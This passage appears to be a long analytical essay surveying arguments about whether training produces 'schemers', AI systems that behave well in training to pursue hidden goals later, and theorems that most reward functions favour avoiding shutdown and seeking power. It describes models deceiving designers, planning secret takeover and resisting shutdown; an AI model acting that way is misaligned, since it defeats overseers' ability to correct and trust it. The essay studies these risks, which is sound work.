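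Training might easily overcome even a huge majority of schemer goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and supposes that each step of training can rule out at least half of the remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the majority, and he understands that training a very large network may take more than a million. However, those hundred steps have to work against schemers in particular. The reward cannot do this if schemers and non-schemers earn exactly the same amount, so something else has to put schemers at a disadvantage. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer needs to work out that it should behave well.

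Carlsmith gives more weight to a version he calls "hazy". There seem to be "lots of ways" for training to produce a schemer that earns full reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further account of why training won't produce one. This version assumes only that having many routes to an outcome is some reason to take the outcome seriously, not that individual systems are equally probable. Carlsmith would not give significant weight to the possibility that a system behaves well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that requires one very particular goal.

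For example, suppose someone has a credence of 1/5 that training works like a random draw from individual systems, which would make a schemer almost certain. If they otherwise treat the four classes as equally likely, their credence in a schemer is about 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/4) = 2/5. If they are otherwise certain that training will *not* produce a schemer, it is still about 1/5. The greater number of possible schemers matters here in proportion to how plausible it is that training is like a random draw, and the hazy argument includes no estimate of that.

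Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled. He also suspects that he may find it persuasive partly because people around him take scheming seriously. Even so, it accounts for a good part of his estimate that standard training of an advanced, goal-directed system that understands its situation has about a 25 per cent chance of producing a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They object that the hazy argument still applies the principle of indifference to an ill-defined set of "ways". This objection is strong against anyone who wants to derive a probability from the argument, but weaker against someone who only asks why the probability should be as low as 0.1 per cent. That figure also needs a reason, and Belrose and Pope look for one in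 the biases of training.

### Earlier versions by Xu and Hubinger

Mark Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, asks what a *random* system that pursues the training objective would be like. It might pursue the objective as its own ultimate goal, because its ultimate goal is to find out what the designers want and do it, or as a means to something else. He illustrates the three cases with people who do what the Christian God wants, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus wants the same things as God, Martin Luther wants to follow the Bible, and Blaise Pascal wants to go to heaven. Only one person fits the first case and a few may fit the second, but anyone who shared Pascal's beliefs could fit the third, whatever they cared about.

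Xu also argues, more abstractly, that a capable system pursues many things, most of them only as means, so most of the systems that pursue any given objective should be pursuing it as a means. This conclusion needs a further premise. If a hundred systems each have a different ultimate goal but all pursue money, energy and survival as means, then three quarters of their pursuits are means. But if only one of those systems pursues stamps, and stamps are its ultimate goal, then no system pursues stamps as a means. The argument therefore requires the training objective to be more like money than stamps. Xu argues that it is, because a system that knows it is in training has a reason to pursue that objective almost whatever its ultimate goal is.

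SGD in the title stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. Xu argues that a random system would probably be deceptive, so we should expect a system produced by gradient descent to be deceptive too, unless someone shows that gradient descent favours the alternatives. He adds that gradient descent seems to favour deception, because once a proxy goal agrees with the objective in 99 per cent of cases, correcting it further brings little extra reward and so happens slowly. Meanwhile the system keeps learning about its own training, and may learn enough to start deceiving its designers before its goal is fully corrected.

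In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger uses the same three figures to connect number with simplicity. For part of the talk, he assumes that training reaches essentially the same simple solution whichever path it takes, and argues that because there are more Pascals, it takes less information to pick one out. He supposes that all the candidates have the same world knowledge and planning ability, so only their goals differ in complexity. The description of the intended goal gets longer as the designers' wishes get more complicated, while that of the simplest long-term goal stays the same length. For a complicated enough objective, the simplest system should therefore be a schemer. Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower, because they have to work out that good behaviour serves their goal.

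Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a class with the simplicity of its members. If everyone in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, we need less evidence to establish that the murderer is a man than that he is a man with brown hair and a dog, but only because more people fit the first description. Similarly, there could be a great many schemers even if none of them has a simple goal.

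### Weighting goals by simplicity

A repaired version of the argument accounts for how simple each goal is as well as how many goals there are. Each goal is written as a string of bits in some description language. If a goal's shortest description is *L* bits long, its weight is 2^(−*L*), the probability of getting that string by tossing a fair coin *L* times. To get the probability of a goal that fits the training, we divide its weight by the total weight of all the goals that fit.

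Suppose the intended goal takes 10 bits, so its weight is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. There are also 1,000 unintended goals, which all take the same number of bits as each other.

| Length of each unintended goal | Total weight of all 1,000 | Odds of an unintended goal | Probability of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.98 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 15 bits | 0.031 | 31 to 1 | 3% |
| 20 bits | 0.00095 | about even | 51% |
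| 25 bits | 0.00003 | 1 to 33 | 97% |

If the unintended goals are as short as the intended one, weighting goals by length gives the same answer as counting them. If the intended goal takes 10 bits and the unintended ones take 20 bits each, 1,000 unintended goals together weigh about as much as the intended one. In general, *N* unintended goals outweigh the intended one by a factor of *N* × 2^(*k* − *m*), where *k* is the length of the intended goal and *m* is the length of each unintended one. Adding one bit to every unintended goal therefore cancels the effect of doubling their number.

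Weighting solves some of the problems with plain counting. It can handle an infinite list of goals, because the total weight stays finite as long as no goal's description is the beginning of another's. It can also make splitting a goal harmless. Suppose "go right" takes 20 bits, and we split it into "keep moving right" and "reach the far wall", which take 21 bits each. The two parts together weigh as much as the original, so the probability of "get the coin" doesn't change. When we counted goals equally, the same split reduced it from 1/2 to 1/3.

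A comment below Belrose and Pope's post describes counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing. For example, if a program reads a goal from a 20-bit memory and ignores any bits left over, a 10-bit goal leaves 10 bits free. That goal can therefore be stored in 1,024 ways, while a 20-bit goal can be stored in only one. If we treat all contents of the memory as equally likely, a goal that is *L* bits long has probability 2^(−*L*). The repaired argument therefore still relies on indifference, but over bits instead of goals. Hubinger accuses Belrose and Pope of making a basic mathematical mistake about this kind of weighting in their parody, which uses counting to predict that networks will fail on new data.

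The biggest difficulty is that the lengths depend on the description language. In a language with a short word for "coin" but none for "right", "get the coin" may be the shorter goal, and in another language it may be the longer. With a translation program, any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in any other, so changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description. People often ignore this constant, but Carlsmith is not convinced that we can here. In the table, five bits separate even odds from odds of 31 to 1, and a translation program could easily be longer than that.

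Belrose and Pope point out that if an efficient language is one that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely". An intuition that paperclips are a simpler goal than helpfulness would then not be evidence about training. To choose the language without assuming the answer, we would need to know which goals training makes easy to learn.

Carlsmith doubts that differences in length matter much in a large network. Schemers and non-schemers would both need to understand what the designers want, so wanting it may add only the length of a pointer to a concept the network already has. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer would take at most 50 bits on average. If each bit uses one weight, that is a negligible share of a network with a trillion weights. But if probability halves with every bit, a goal that needs 50 extra bits is 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion)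 times less likely. The repaired argument therefore needs evidence that training penalises length this severely, and Carlsmith does not assume that it does.

A severe penalty would also imply that if the simplest long-term goal happened to be "maximise hydrogen", training should tend to produce a system with that goal, even if every training level was about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. One could reply that concepts which come up often in training are easier to turn into goals, but that would make the intended goal more likely too.

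### Do unintended goals dominate under every reasonable measure?

Some defenders of counting arguments think the choice of measure makes little difference. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 blog post, compares these arguments to Bertrand's question about random chords, which has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. A commenter replies that friendly goals would make up a very small part of almost any space of possibilities, unless someone built a lot of specific information into it. If that is right, we don't need to choose a description language. Even a person with an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probability functions, could conclude that an unintended goal is more likely, because it would be more likely under every function in the set.

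The commenter makes a good point that if we knew nothing about how a superintelligent system came about, we would not give even odds that it would pursue some bizarre and very specific project. The intended goal is also very specific, so without information about training, it is hard to see why we should give it better odds. The post's author agrees that even odds would be wrong, but thinks that such deep ignorance may not justify any definite probability.

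The author also objects that the commenter has made "a counting argument about counting arguments". To say that *almost any* measure favours unintended goals, we would need a measure over the set of measures, and Shackel found the same regress with the chords. This objection doesn't apply to the stronger claim that unintended goals dominate under *every* reasonable measure, because that claim doesn't require measuring the set of measures. But it would still need a proof. In its simplest form, the claim is that under every reasonable measure, the unintended goals that earn full reward have a larger total weight than the intended goals that do.

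A proof would need to define "reasonable" without assuming the conclusion. The claim is false for measures in general, since we could invent a language in which the intended goal takes one bit and every other goal takes at least a hundred. Defenders would reject that language because it contains specific information about the intended goal. But training also supplies such information. A network that has seen thousands of levels with a coin in them may be able to represent "coin" in very few bits, and we cannot exclude every measure that reflects what the network has learned. Belrose asks how anyone has established a measure on possible minds that isn't arbitrary, and suggests that systems trained on similar data may converge on similar values.

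"Unintended" needs a definition too. "Get the coin, except in level 9,000,417" is not exactly what the designers wanted, and there are endless goals like it. A proof that such goals outnumber "get the coin" would be no cause for alarm. The claim matters only if it is about goals that lead to seriously different behaviour, and those are harder to count. Theorems about power-seeking come closer to supporting that claim, because they are about how agents with many different goals would behave.

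The comparison must also leave out goals that training would eliminate. The post suggests that of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. The commenter accepts that nearly all the work is finding out how training changes the initial odds. Varied training levels can greatly change the odds of many proxy goals, such as "go right". They would change the odds of schemers much less if Carlsmith is right that almost any long-term goal would lead a schemer to behave well on every level.

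Finally, the reasonable measures would have to include the one that assigns each goal the probability that training produces it. Otherwise, unintended goals could dominate under every measure in the proof even though training nearly always produced the intended one.

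## The case that training's biases, not the number of goals, decide

Belrose and Pope have an example in which counting the possibilities gives a confident and completely wrong prediction about training. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they copy the steps of Carlsmith's strict argument but replace scheming with overfitting, which means fitting the training data and then failing on new data:

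1. A network that succeeds on new data has to compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new data.
3. In this sense, more possible networks overfit than succeed.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a network that overfits.

Researchers once took this conclusion seriously. Before very large networks became common, they often assumed that a model with more adjustable numbers than data points was bound to overfit. A popular 2006 textbook illustrates the problem with curves that pass through every data point, but almost all of these curves predict the next point very badly.

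The essay's main numerical example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add four-digit numbers. The training set contained only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits those 992 can give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each of the other 99,999,008 problems. If we picked one such function at random, it would get about 5,000 of the other problems right, and the chance that it would get even half right is about one in a number with 185 million digits. Belrose and Pope point out that networks nevertheless learn to solve problems outside this training set.

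Wider networks usually do better on new data and never do worse, provided that engineers adjust the starting weights and the step size to suit the width. This also conflicts with counting arguments, which imply that bigger networks do worse because they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad.

Networks can compute functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on a set of held-back examples while they learned the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a separate test, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent. The bad networks' weights were usually quite close to the good one's, so ordinary training passes near many bad solutions without ending up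 at them.

These results are strong evidence against treating training as a random draw from the functions that fit, but weaker evidence that training produces the intended goal, because the new addition problems were of the same kind as the old ones. An agent that always heads right in the coin game does not overfit in this sense, since it succeeds on new levels of the same kind. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues as showing that performance in training predicts performance on quite different test data. But a commenter on their essay notes that a central plot in that work seems to compare two sets of test results rather than training results with test results.

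### Whether one wrong prediction discredits counting

Carlsmith replied that it was reasonable to give overfitting a high probability before seeing the evidence. He returns to the example of Bob, who has gone out to eat in a town where most of the restaurants are Chinese. Suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have led us to expect that he saw a film. But being wrong about the golf is little evidence about where Bob eats, and we still need some way to guess.

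If we had seen Bob seek out Mexican food in another town full of Chinese restaurants, we would have some reason to expect him to choose it again. Similarly, the evidence on overfitting would count against scheming if it revealed a preference in training that also worked against schemers. Carlsmith asks what that preference could be. If training favours simple solutions, schemers may be simple too. If it favours networks that behave alike in training and afterwards, a schemer may also qualify, because it pursues the same long-term goal throughout.

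This reply protects a modest use of counting but not the strict argument. In the earlier example, someone's credence in a schemer was about 2/5, partly because they gave 1/5 to the idea that training works like a random draw. The evidence on overfitting reduces that 1/5 to practically zero, so their credence in a schemer falls to 1/4. It does not fall further, because the evidence doesn't bear on how to choose among Carlsmith's four classes of system.

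Belrose and Pope would also object to the 1/4, since it assumes equal probabilities. In their view, that assumption works for dice and coins only because people design or choose them to be fair. Carlsmith answers with a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. Nobody designed the town to pick murderers fairly, yet it seems right to spread our credence widely over the residents. He thinks critics of counting should explain such cases. That is a fair request, but someone could accept spreading credence over the residents and still doubt that we know how to divide possible networks into comparable cases.

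Another commenter attributes the success of modern networks to years of research on techniques that discourage overfitting, and suspects that the first networks able to scheme may do so by default. Scheming is also harder to fix by trial and error, because engineers can detect overfitting by testing a network on examples held back from training, but a competent schemer would pass that test.

### Counting functions or counting programs

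Hubinger explains the mathematical mistake he sees in the overfitting parody with a program that learns from points on a straight line. A huge number of programs draw the line, even though there seems to be only one way to learn it and endless ways to memorise the points and do something else between them. We can make these programs by taking the shortest one and adding code that has no effect.

The addition problems show how much difference this makes. Suppose a program has 20,000 bits of memory and needs 1,000 of them to add correctly. The other 19,000 bits can take any values, so 2^19,000 settings of the memory produce a program that adds. A list of the 992 training answers takes about 14,000 bits, which leaves 6,000 for everything the program does on other problems, so at most 2^6,000 settings begin with that list. Only one function adds correctly and a vast number memorise, but the settings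 that add outnumber those that memorise by a factor of at least 2^13,000. If we count settings instead of functions, we should therefore expect the program to succeed on new problems.

One participant in the debate asks what counting the possibilities adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The number of wrong guesses is irrelevant because most of them are improbable. Similarly, a long list of unintended goals proves little until we know how probable each goal is.

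Belrose argues that weighting programs by length is not indifference, since it makes short programs exponentially more probable than long ones. Hubinger replies that the weighting starts by treating 0 and 1 as equally likely at each place in the program, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Both are right, because indifference over bits favours short programs, just as indifference over side length favoured small volumes in the cube example. It matters more whether networks resemble these programs. Belrose sees no reason to think they do, and Hubinger says he brought the programs in to show where the parody fails, not as his main reason to expect deception.

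Alex Turner, who had read a draft of the essay, made a related argument in a memo. He agrees that a sound argument cannot rest on counting functions, and thinks it would have to measure how much of the space of possible *weights* produces a schemer. This differs from counting functions because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and there is some evidence that it approximates how likely training is to find a given function. But Turner doubts that anyone understands networks well enough to estimate it for scheming, so he thinks the existing counting arguments provide practically no evidence.

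Hubinger agrees that counting functions is unsound, but says that he never intended to do so. Turner finds this hard to reconcile with Hubinger's talk, in which he says that there is essentially only one system of the kind represented by Jesus. There might be only one such function, but many different settings of the weights would compute it, since we can reorder a network's units without changing what it computes. Hubinger answers that the talk was a high-level explanation. He does not estimate in the talk how much of the space of weights belongs to each kind of system.

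Turner's conclusion is narrower than the title of Belrose and Pope's essay suggests. He discusses networks trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted using human feedback. He sets aside systems deliberately trained to act on their own, and he does not claim that making AI safe is easy.

### Why a capable schemer is different

A commenter expected training to favour the simplest goal compatible with good performance. The commenter noted that in the coin game, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels was enough to make agents pursue the coin. Countless strange goals also fit those levels, but the agents did not learn them. In reply, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that simple goals should be more probable, but denied that training data rules out the simplest ones.

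Byrnes replies that for a sufficiently capable system, *every* goal is compatible with good performance. A system that wanted the world to be as black as possible would still fetch the coin wherever the engineers put it, because good behaviour in training would help it make the world blacker later. If training selected the simplest goal, that goal would probably have nothing to do with coins. He adds that the agents in the coin game are far too limited to scheme. If we had other reasons to set scheming aside, he would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of disaster.

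This is the best reason to treat scheming differently from overfitting, since new training levels would not reduce the number of goals that fit. But a network cannot scheme at the start of training. An agent that wants blackness does not yet know that fetching coins will help it get blackness, so this goal earns no reward and training does not strengthen it. Byrnes's argument applies only if the system still has an unsuitable goal when it learns enough to scheme, or acquires one afterwards. Whether either happens depends on the order in which training develops knowledge and goals.

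A commenter makes a similar objection using the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips and is penalized for demolishing a homeless shelter to expand its factory. Training could teach it to hide its intentions and plan a secret takeover, but it could also teach it to make a lot of paperclips without doing anything extreme, which seems simpler and takes less computation. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, because the system must track both the truth and its cover story, but he thinks this might be only infinitesimal evidence against deception. Carlsmith gives the extra reasoning that schemers must do more weight than any advantage they get from simpler goals.

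### Whether goals cause behaviour or summarise it

Huemer's rule applies indifference only to the most basic description. Under this rule, if a network's goal causes its behaviour, we can be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over functions, and the parody about overfitting does not apply. Belrose and Pope reject the rule, and also argue that it would not support the argument from counting goals, because goals are not basic.

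Belrose and Pope call the view they oppose goal realism. It suggests a picture, described by Carlsmith, in which a system has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine". If someone changed the contents of the slot, the engine would immediately start to pursue the new goal. Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying behaviour. On this view, a network learns habits that different situations trigger, and people may then find it useful to summarise those habits by attributing a goal.

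One of their reasons is that a goal slot makes a system less efficient. Beren Millidge argues that a system whose engine can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and cannot take full advantage of shortcuts that suit only that goal. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for one task than by assembling it from reusable parts. John Wentworth replies that this does not show what the trained network will look like inside, since evolution also shaped organisms as wholes and they turned out to be very modular.

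Even an explicit internal objective might not become the goal of the whole system. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system searched through vastly more plans, they would expect it to find ones that fool the second network, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without ever operating, but not a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator. The example is a good reason not to infer a system's goals from one of its parts, though endless cleaning is still not what the designers wanted. The planner also scores plans against patterns in old cases, and a system that predicted the consequences of its plans might behave differently.

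Belrose and Pope also argue that behaviour is more basic than goals, because a system's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would also change in some possible situation. This does not settle whether goals explain behaviour or behaviour explains goals. Any two diseases might differ in some possible symptom, but the disease would still explain the symptoms.

Carlsmith gives an example in which a goal seems to explain behaviour. Someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and can represent both that goal and how the ticket serves it. If an AI plans this way, its goal is more than a convenient summary of its behaviour. He grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a weaker sense.

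The disagreement over goal realism is smaller than it looks. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, objected that one can expect AI systems to pursue goals robustly without accepting any strong form of goal realism. Belrose answered that they had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. The section on realism was for readers who still wanted to apply indifference to goals, and for them it considerably weakens the argument from counting goals. But it does not make schemers improbable, because Huemer's rule would then require us to look at the weights or at whatever produced them, and nobody has measured how many of those lead to scheming.

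### Fodor's frog

Belrose and Pope also claim that goal realism leads to absurd conclusions, citing an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, and where frogs evolved, small black dots in the air were usually flies. A frog that aimed at black dots would have caught as many flies as one that aimed at flies, so natural selection could not favour the second frog over the first. Fodor concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection.

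Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who thinks Fodor wrongly assumed that a frog has an inner goal with an exact content. On their view, real representations are fuzzy, so there may be no fact about whether the frog aims at flies or dots. Evolution and training then have an easier task than Fodor supposed, because they only have to produce systems that behave correctly in all the situations those systems are likely to encounter.

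David Mathers, commenting on the essay, replies that this confuses the claim that inner representations exist with the claim that they have exact contents. A pattern of activity in the frog's brain might really exist, represent something and cause the frog to snap, even if nothing determines whether it represents flies or dots. Someone can therefore accept the first claim without the second. Mathers seems to be right, and the frog example does not refute a realist who says only that goals are real parts of the system.

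Fuzziness also doesn't remove the problem of underdetermined objectives. If someone flicks black pellets past the frog, it will either snap at them or ignore them, and we can ask which without settling what the frog represents. Similarly, moving the coin in the coin game makes the two agents behave differently. Reductionism removes only the differences between goals that would never show up in behaviour.

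The phrase "likely to encounter" is also a problem, because a system may later encounter situations absent from its training. One commenter points to fertility rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Human behaviour that led to many children in our ancestors' surroundings can lead to very few in ours.

### What training might be biased towards

To justify a probability as low as 0.1 per cent, Belrose and Pope need evidence that training works against schemers, as well as reasons to reject the counting argument. They briefly offer two pieces of evidence. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically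 when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed.

These points are relevant but do not support such a low figure. A system that writes out its reasoning can follow a long argument by using a shallow network many times. Language models also have to respond sharply to small changes in wording, since one "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction. A general preference for smooth functions evidently does not prevent training from producing sharp changes in output when they earn reward.

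Belrose and Pope also argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards what humans want, or it would not be economically useful. A commenter suggests that it is useful instead because engineers have become good at predicting how networks generalise. When a network behaves badly on new data, they guess what the training set lacked, add more varied examples and try again. This would make networks useful even if training had no built-in preference for human wishes, though it would work best for failures that engineers can see.

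Barnett thought it was too early to be so confident about future systems. He also thought the essay left out a more plausible route to scheming, through training data or rewards that favour systems that deceive people. Belrose saw no need to address this without a concrete proposal. But if raters approve of a convincing lie more often than an honest admission of failure, training will favour the lie, regardless of how many possible goals involve lying.

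Carlsmith treats a count of goals as a starting point for someone who knows little about training. He accepts that good direct evidence about training's biases could quickly outweigh it, just as learning that Bob hates Chinese food outweighs a count of restaurants.

### Bertrand's chords and the goals of AI

The May 2026 blog post that compares counting goals to choosing a random chord attributes the disagreement over how common friendly AI systems are to the different ways people simplify the same complicated systems. It compares an AI's goals to a map. The Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and describing AI systems by their goals may distort the proportions of friendly and unfriendly systems just as badly.

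The commenter's reply that friendly goals are rare on almost any description is, as the author says, itself a count over descriptions. But the commenter also has a more concrete argument. Bertrand did not specify how to draw the chord, whereas a real network has a definite list of weights. Among all possible settings of a gigantic network's weights, at some fixed precision, some would produce a superintelligent system, and the commenter expects only a vanishingly small share of these systems to be friendly.

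The author considers this a more reasonable starting point. Unlike Belrose and Pope, he accepts that counting provides some evidence, but he gives a count less weight the further it is from how engineers train systems. The complete list of settings defines what we are counting but doesn't show how training moves through it. The list also includes enormous numbers of networks that no training run would approach.

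A similar exchange took place below Belrose and Pope's essay. One participant held that unintended ways of generalising vastly outweigh the intended ones under every reasonable measure he had tried. Another asked why this argument would not also rule out everything deep learning already does well. For instance, language models that learned to follow instructions from English examples can follow instructions in other languages. This shows that training can pick out a rare and useful way of generalising, but not that it will do so for a goal whose failures appear only when a system can act without supervision.

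The 2026 commenter gave figures for how training might change the odds, describing them as the first numbers that came to mind. A superintelligent network with random weights might have a 1 in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. For one developed from a network already trained on human text, the chance might be about 20 per cent, and further training might raise it to 50 per cent.

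## What theorems about most goals assume and show

The commenter's odds for a friendly network are guesses, but some researchers have tried to prove what an agent with an unknown goal would do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) count the ways of reassigning rewards among the states an agent could be in. They prove that in many environments, most of these reassignments give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Alex Turner, the lead author, later wrote that existing counting arguments provide practically no evidence of scheming. The critics discussed below accept the proof but dispute what it implies about agents that engineers might train.

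### Counting relabellings

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with Pac-Man, a video game in which the player runs through a maze full of ghosts. Suppose a game can end in only three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can go on to eat either a cherry or an apple. The agent controlling him assigns a reward to each ending and steers towards the highest. If the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

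| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six assignments favour going right, and the same is true for any three different numbers.

The theorem also covers an observer who is unsure of the rewards. Start with any probability distribution over reward functions, where a reward function assigns a number to each state. A relabelling keeps all the numbers and probabilities but changes which states they belong to. For each relabelled distribution *D*′, compare the probability that survival is optimal with the probability that death is. Then

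(number of *D*′ that make survival more probable) ≥ (number of *D*′ that make death more probable).

Turner and colleagues compare this to an election in which each relabelling has one vote. Survival gets at least as many votes as shutdown, and the two tie if, for instance, every ending has the same reward.

The proof pairs each relabelling that favours death with a separate one that favours survival. If a relabelling makes death more likely than survival to be optimal, exchanging the rewards of death and the cherry makes the cherry as likely to be best as death was before, so survival becomes the more probable optimum. Repeating the exchange restores the original, so two different relabellings never turn into the same one. Exchanging death with the apple provides a second match, which is why relabellings that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by two to one in the table.

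Shutdown is like death in this example. The result holds in any environment with finitely many states if the agent maximises its long-run average reward, can never leave the shutdown state, and could instead stay for ever in at least one other state. An agent that gives more weight to immediate rewards is also affected by the states it passes through on the way, so the theorem needs the stricter condition that the options on one side contain an exact copy of the options on the other.

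"Power" in the title has a technical meaning. A state's power is roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward the agent could get from there on. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while one that can choose which of two states to stay in can expect 2/3. Sometimes most goals favour the choice with less power. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path gives access to three final states and the other to two of them. The first path has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the best choice with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour unless the third state has the highest reward.

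### From most relabellings to a probability

The theorem holds for every starting distribution, including one that assigns probability 1 to a single reward function, so it does not assume that all goals are equally probable. For the same reason, it does not establish how probable survival is.

Suppose an observer knows that exactly one ending has a reward, and is 98 per cent sure that it is death, with 1 per cent each for the cherry and the apple. This distribution has three versions, depending on which ending gets the 98 per cent. Survival has a probability of 2 per cent in the observer's own version and 99 per cent in each of the others. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two of the three versions, as the theorem requires, but the observer should still be 98 per cent sure that the agent will go left.

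To conclude that the agent will probably survive, the observer would have to treat the three versions as equally likely. Averaging them gives each ending a 1/3 probability of being best, and the result would be the same if the observer had started with 60 or 100 per cent instead of 98. Giving the relabellings equal credence is therefore the same as applying the principle of indifference to which ending is best.

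Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "most" counts every relabelling equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They think that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under their conditions. But we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Turner and Tadepalli remove a different limitation of the first theorem, that it applies only to agents that choose optimally. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if, for every setting that leads it to a smaller set of outcomes, there are several rearranged settings that lead it to a larger set. If there are *n* distinct rearrangements, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. Picking an outcome at random is retargetable, and so is training a network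 to pursue a reward, if the training is good enough. An older algorithm called DQN is not retargetable in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, because it never learns to leave the first room, whatever the items in the game are worth. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli's discussion of the same game shows that the prediction can depend on what we relabel. Suppose that four of the player's five possible first moves are fatal, and only climbing down a ladder is safe. If we relabel the rewards of the *moves*, at least four times as many relabellings favour a fatal move as favour the ladder. If we relabel the rewards of the *outcomes*, most favour the ladder, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. They reply that these results apply to different decision-makers, one that values moves for their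 own sake and one that chooses by consequences. This is a good answer, but it means we need to know how an agent makes decisions before we can choose which relabellings to count.

### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many possible rewards as a trained agent's goal, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the theorem only to the goals that remain. They treat a goal as a reward function inside the agent, which may differ from the one the engineers used. A goal belongs to the *training-compatible goal set* if, in every state the agent visited during training, the action it has learned to take has the highest expected reward under that goal. In their example, a version of the game CoinRun, the set includes both goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level.

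Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a new state, from which it can either shut down or go on to other states, none of which it saw in training. The rewards of unseen states don't affect the training record, so swapping them still gives a goal in the set. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10 and an unseen room has a reward of 4. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to the room, and after discounting, its visits there are worth twice the reward of a single visit. The room is then worth 8, so the agent shuts down if nothing else is worth more than 10. If we swap the rewards, the room is worth 20 and shutdown is worth 4, so the agent stays on.

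If the agent could return to *n* such rooms, each room gives a different swap, and at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour staying on, or nine tenths with nine rooms. More rooms qualify as the agent gives more weight to later rewards.

This result assumes that no reward is negative. If every state had a reward of −1, an agent would do best to shut down immediately and receive that reward only once, and swapping the equal rewards between states would change nothing. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among their simplifications, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

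Their most important assumption is that training picks the learned goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. There is no uniform distribution over unbounded rewards, but the argument only needs a goal to stay equally probable when we swap the rewards of unseen states. This is again indifference over relabellings, now limited to states outside training.

The assumption is hard to believe for a real network because it implies that training doesn't affect how an agent values new situations. Suppose we put the coin on a ledge in a new level. "Stand on the ledge with the coin" and "stand in an empty corner" are both unseen states, so under the assumption their rewards are interchangeable. An agent trained on thousands of coins would then be no more likely to seek the coin than the corner. The parody about overfitting applies the same assumption to a network's answers to new addition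 problems, yet networks have learned to add.

A weaker version is more plausible. If nothing in training resembled shutdown, we may have no reason to expect the agent to value shutdown more than its other options. But this argument requires a judgement about what the network treats as similar to its training, and the definition of the goal set doesn't include one.

### Desires chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow sets training aside and starts by assuming ignorance about an agent's goals. He examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different ultimate goals would tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and better technology. Bostrom takes this as a reason to think that creating a superintelligent machine would, by default, result in existential catastrophe.

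Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world could turn out. He samples these numbers at random, assuming that our expected value is the same for every outcome, that each number is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and that we learn nothing about the other numbers from knowing one. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value for her.

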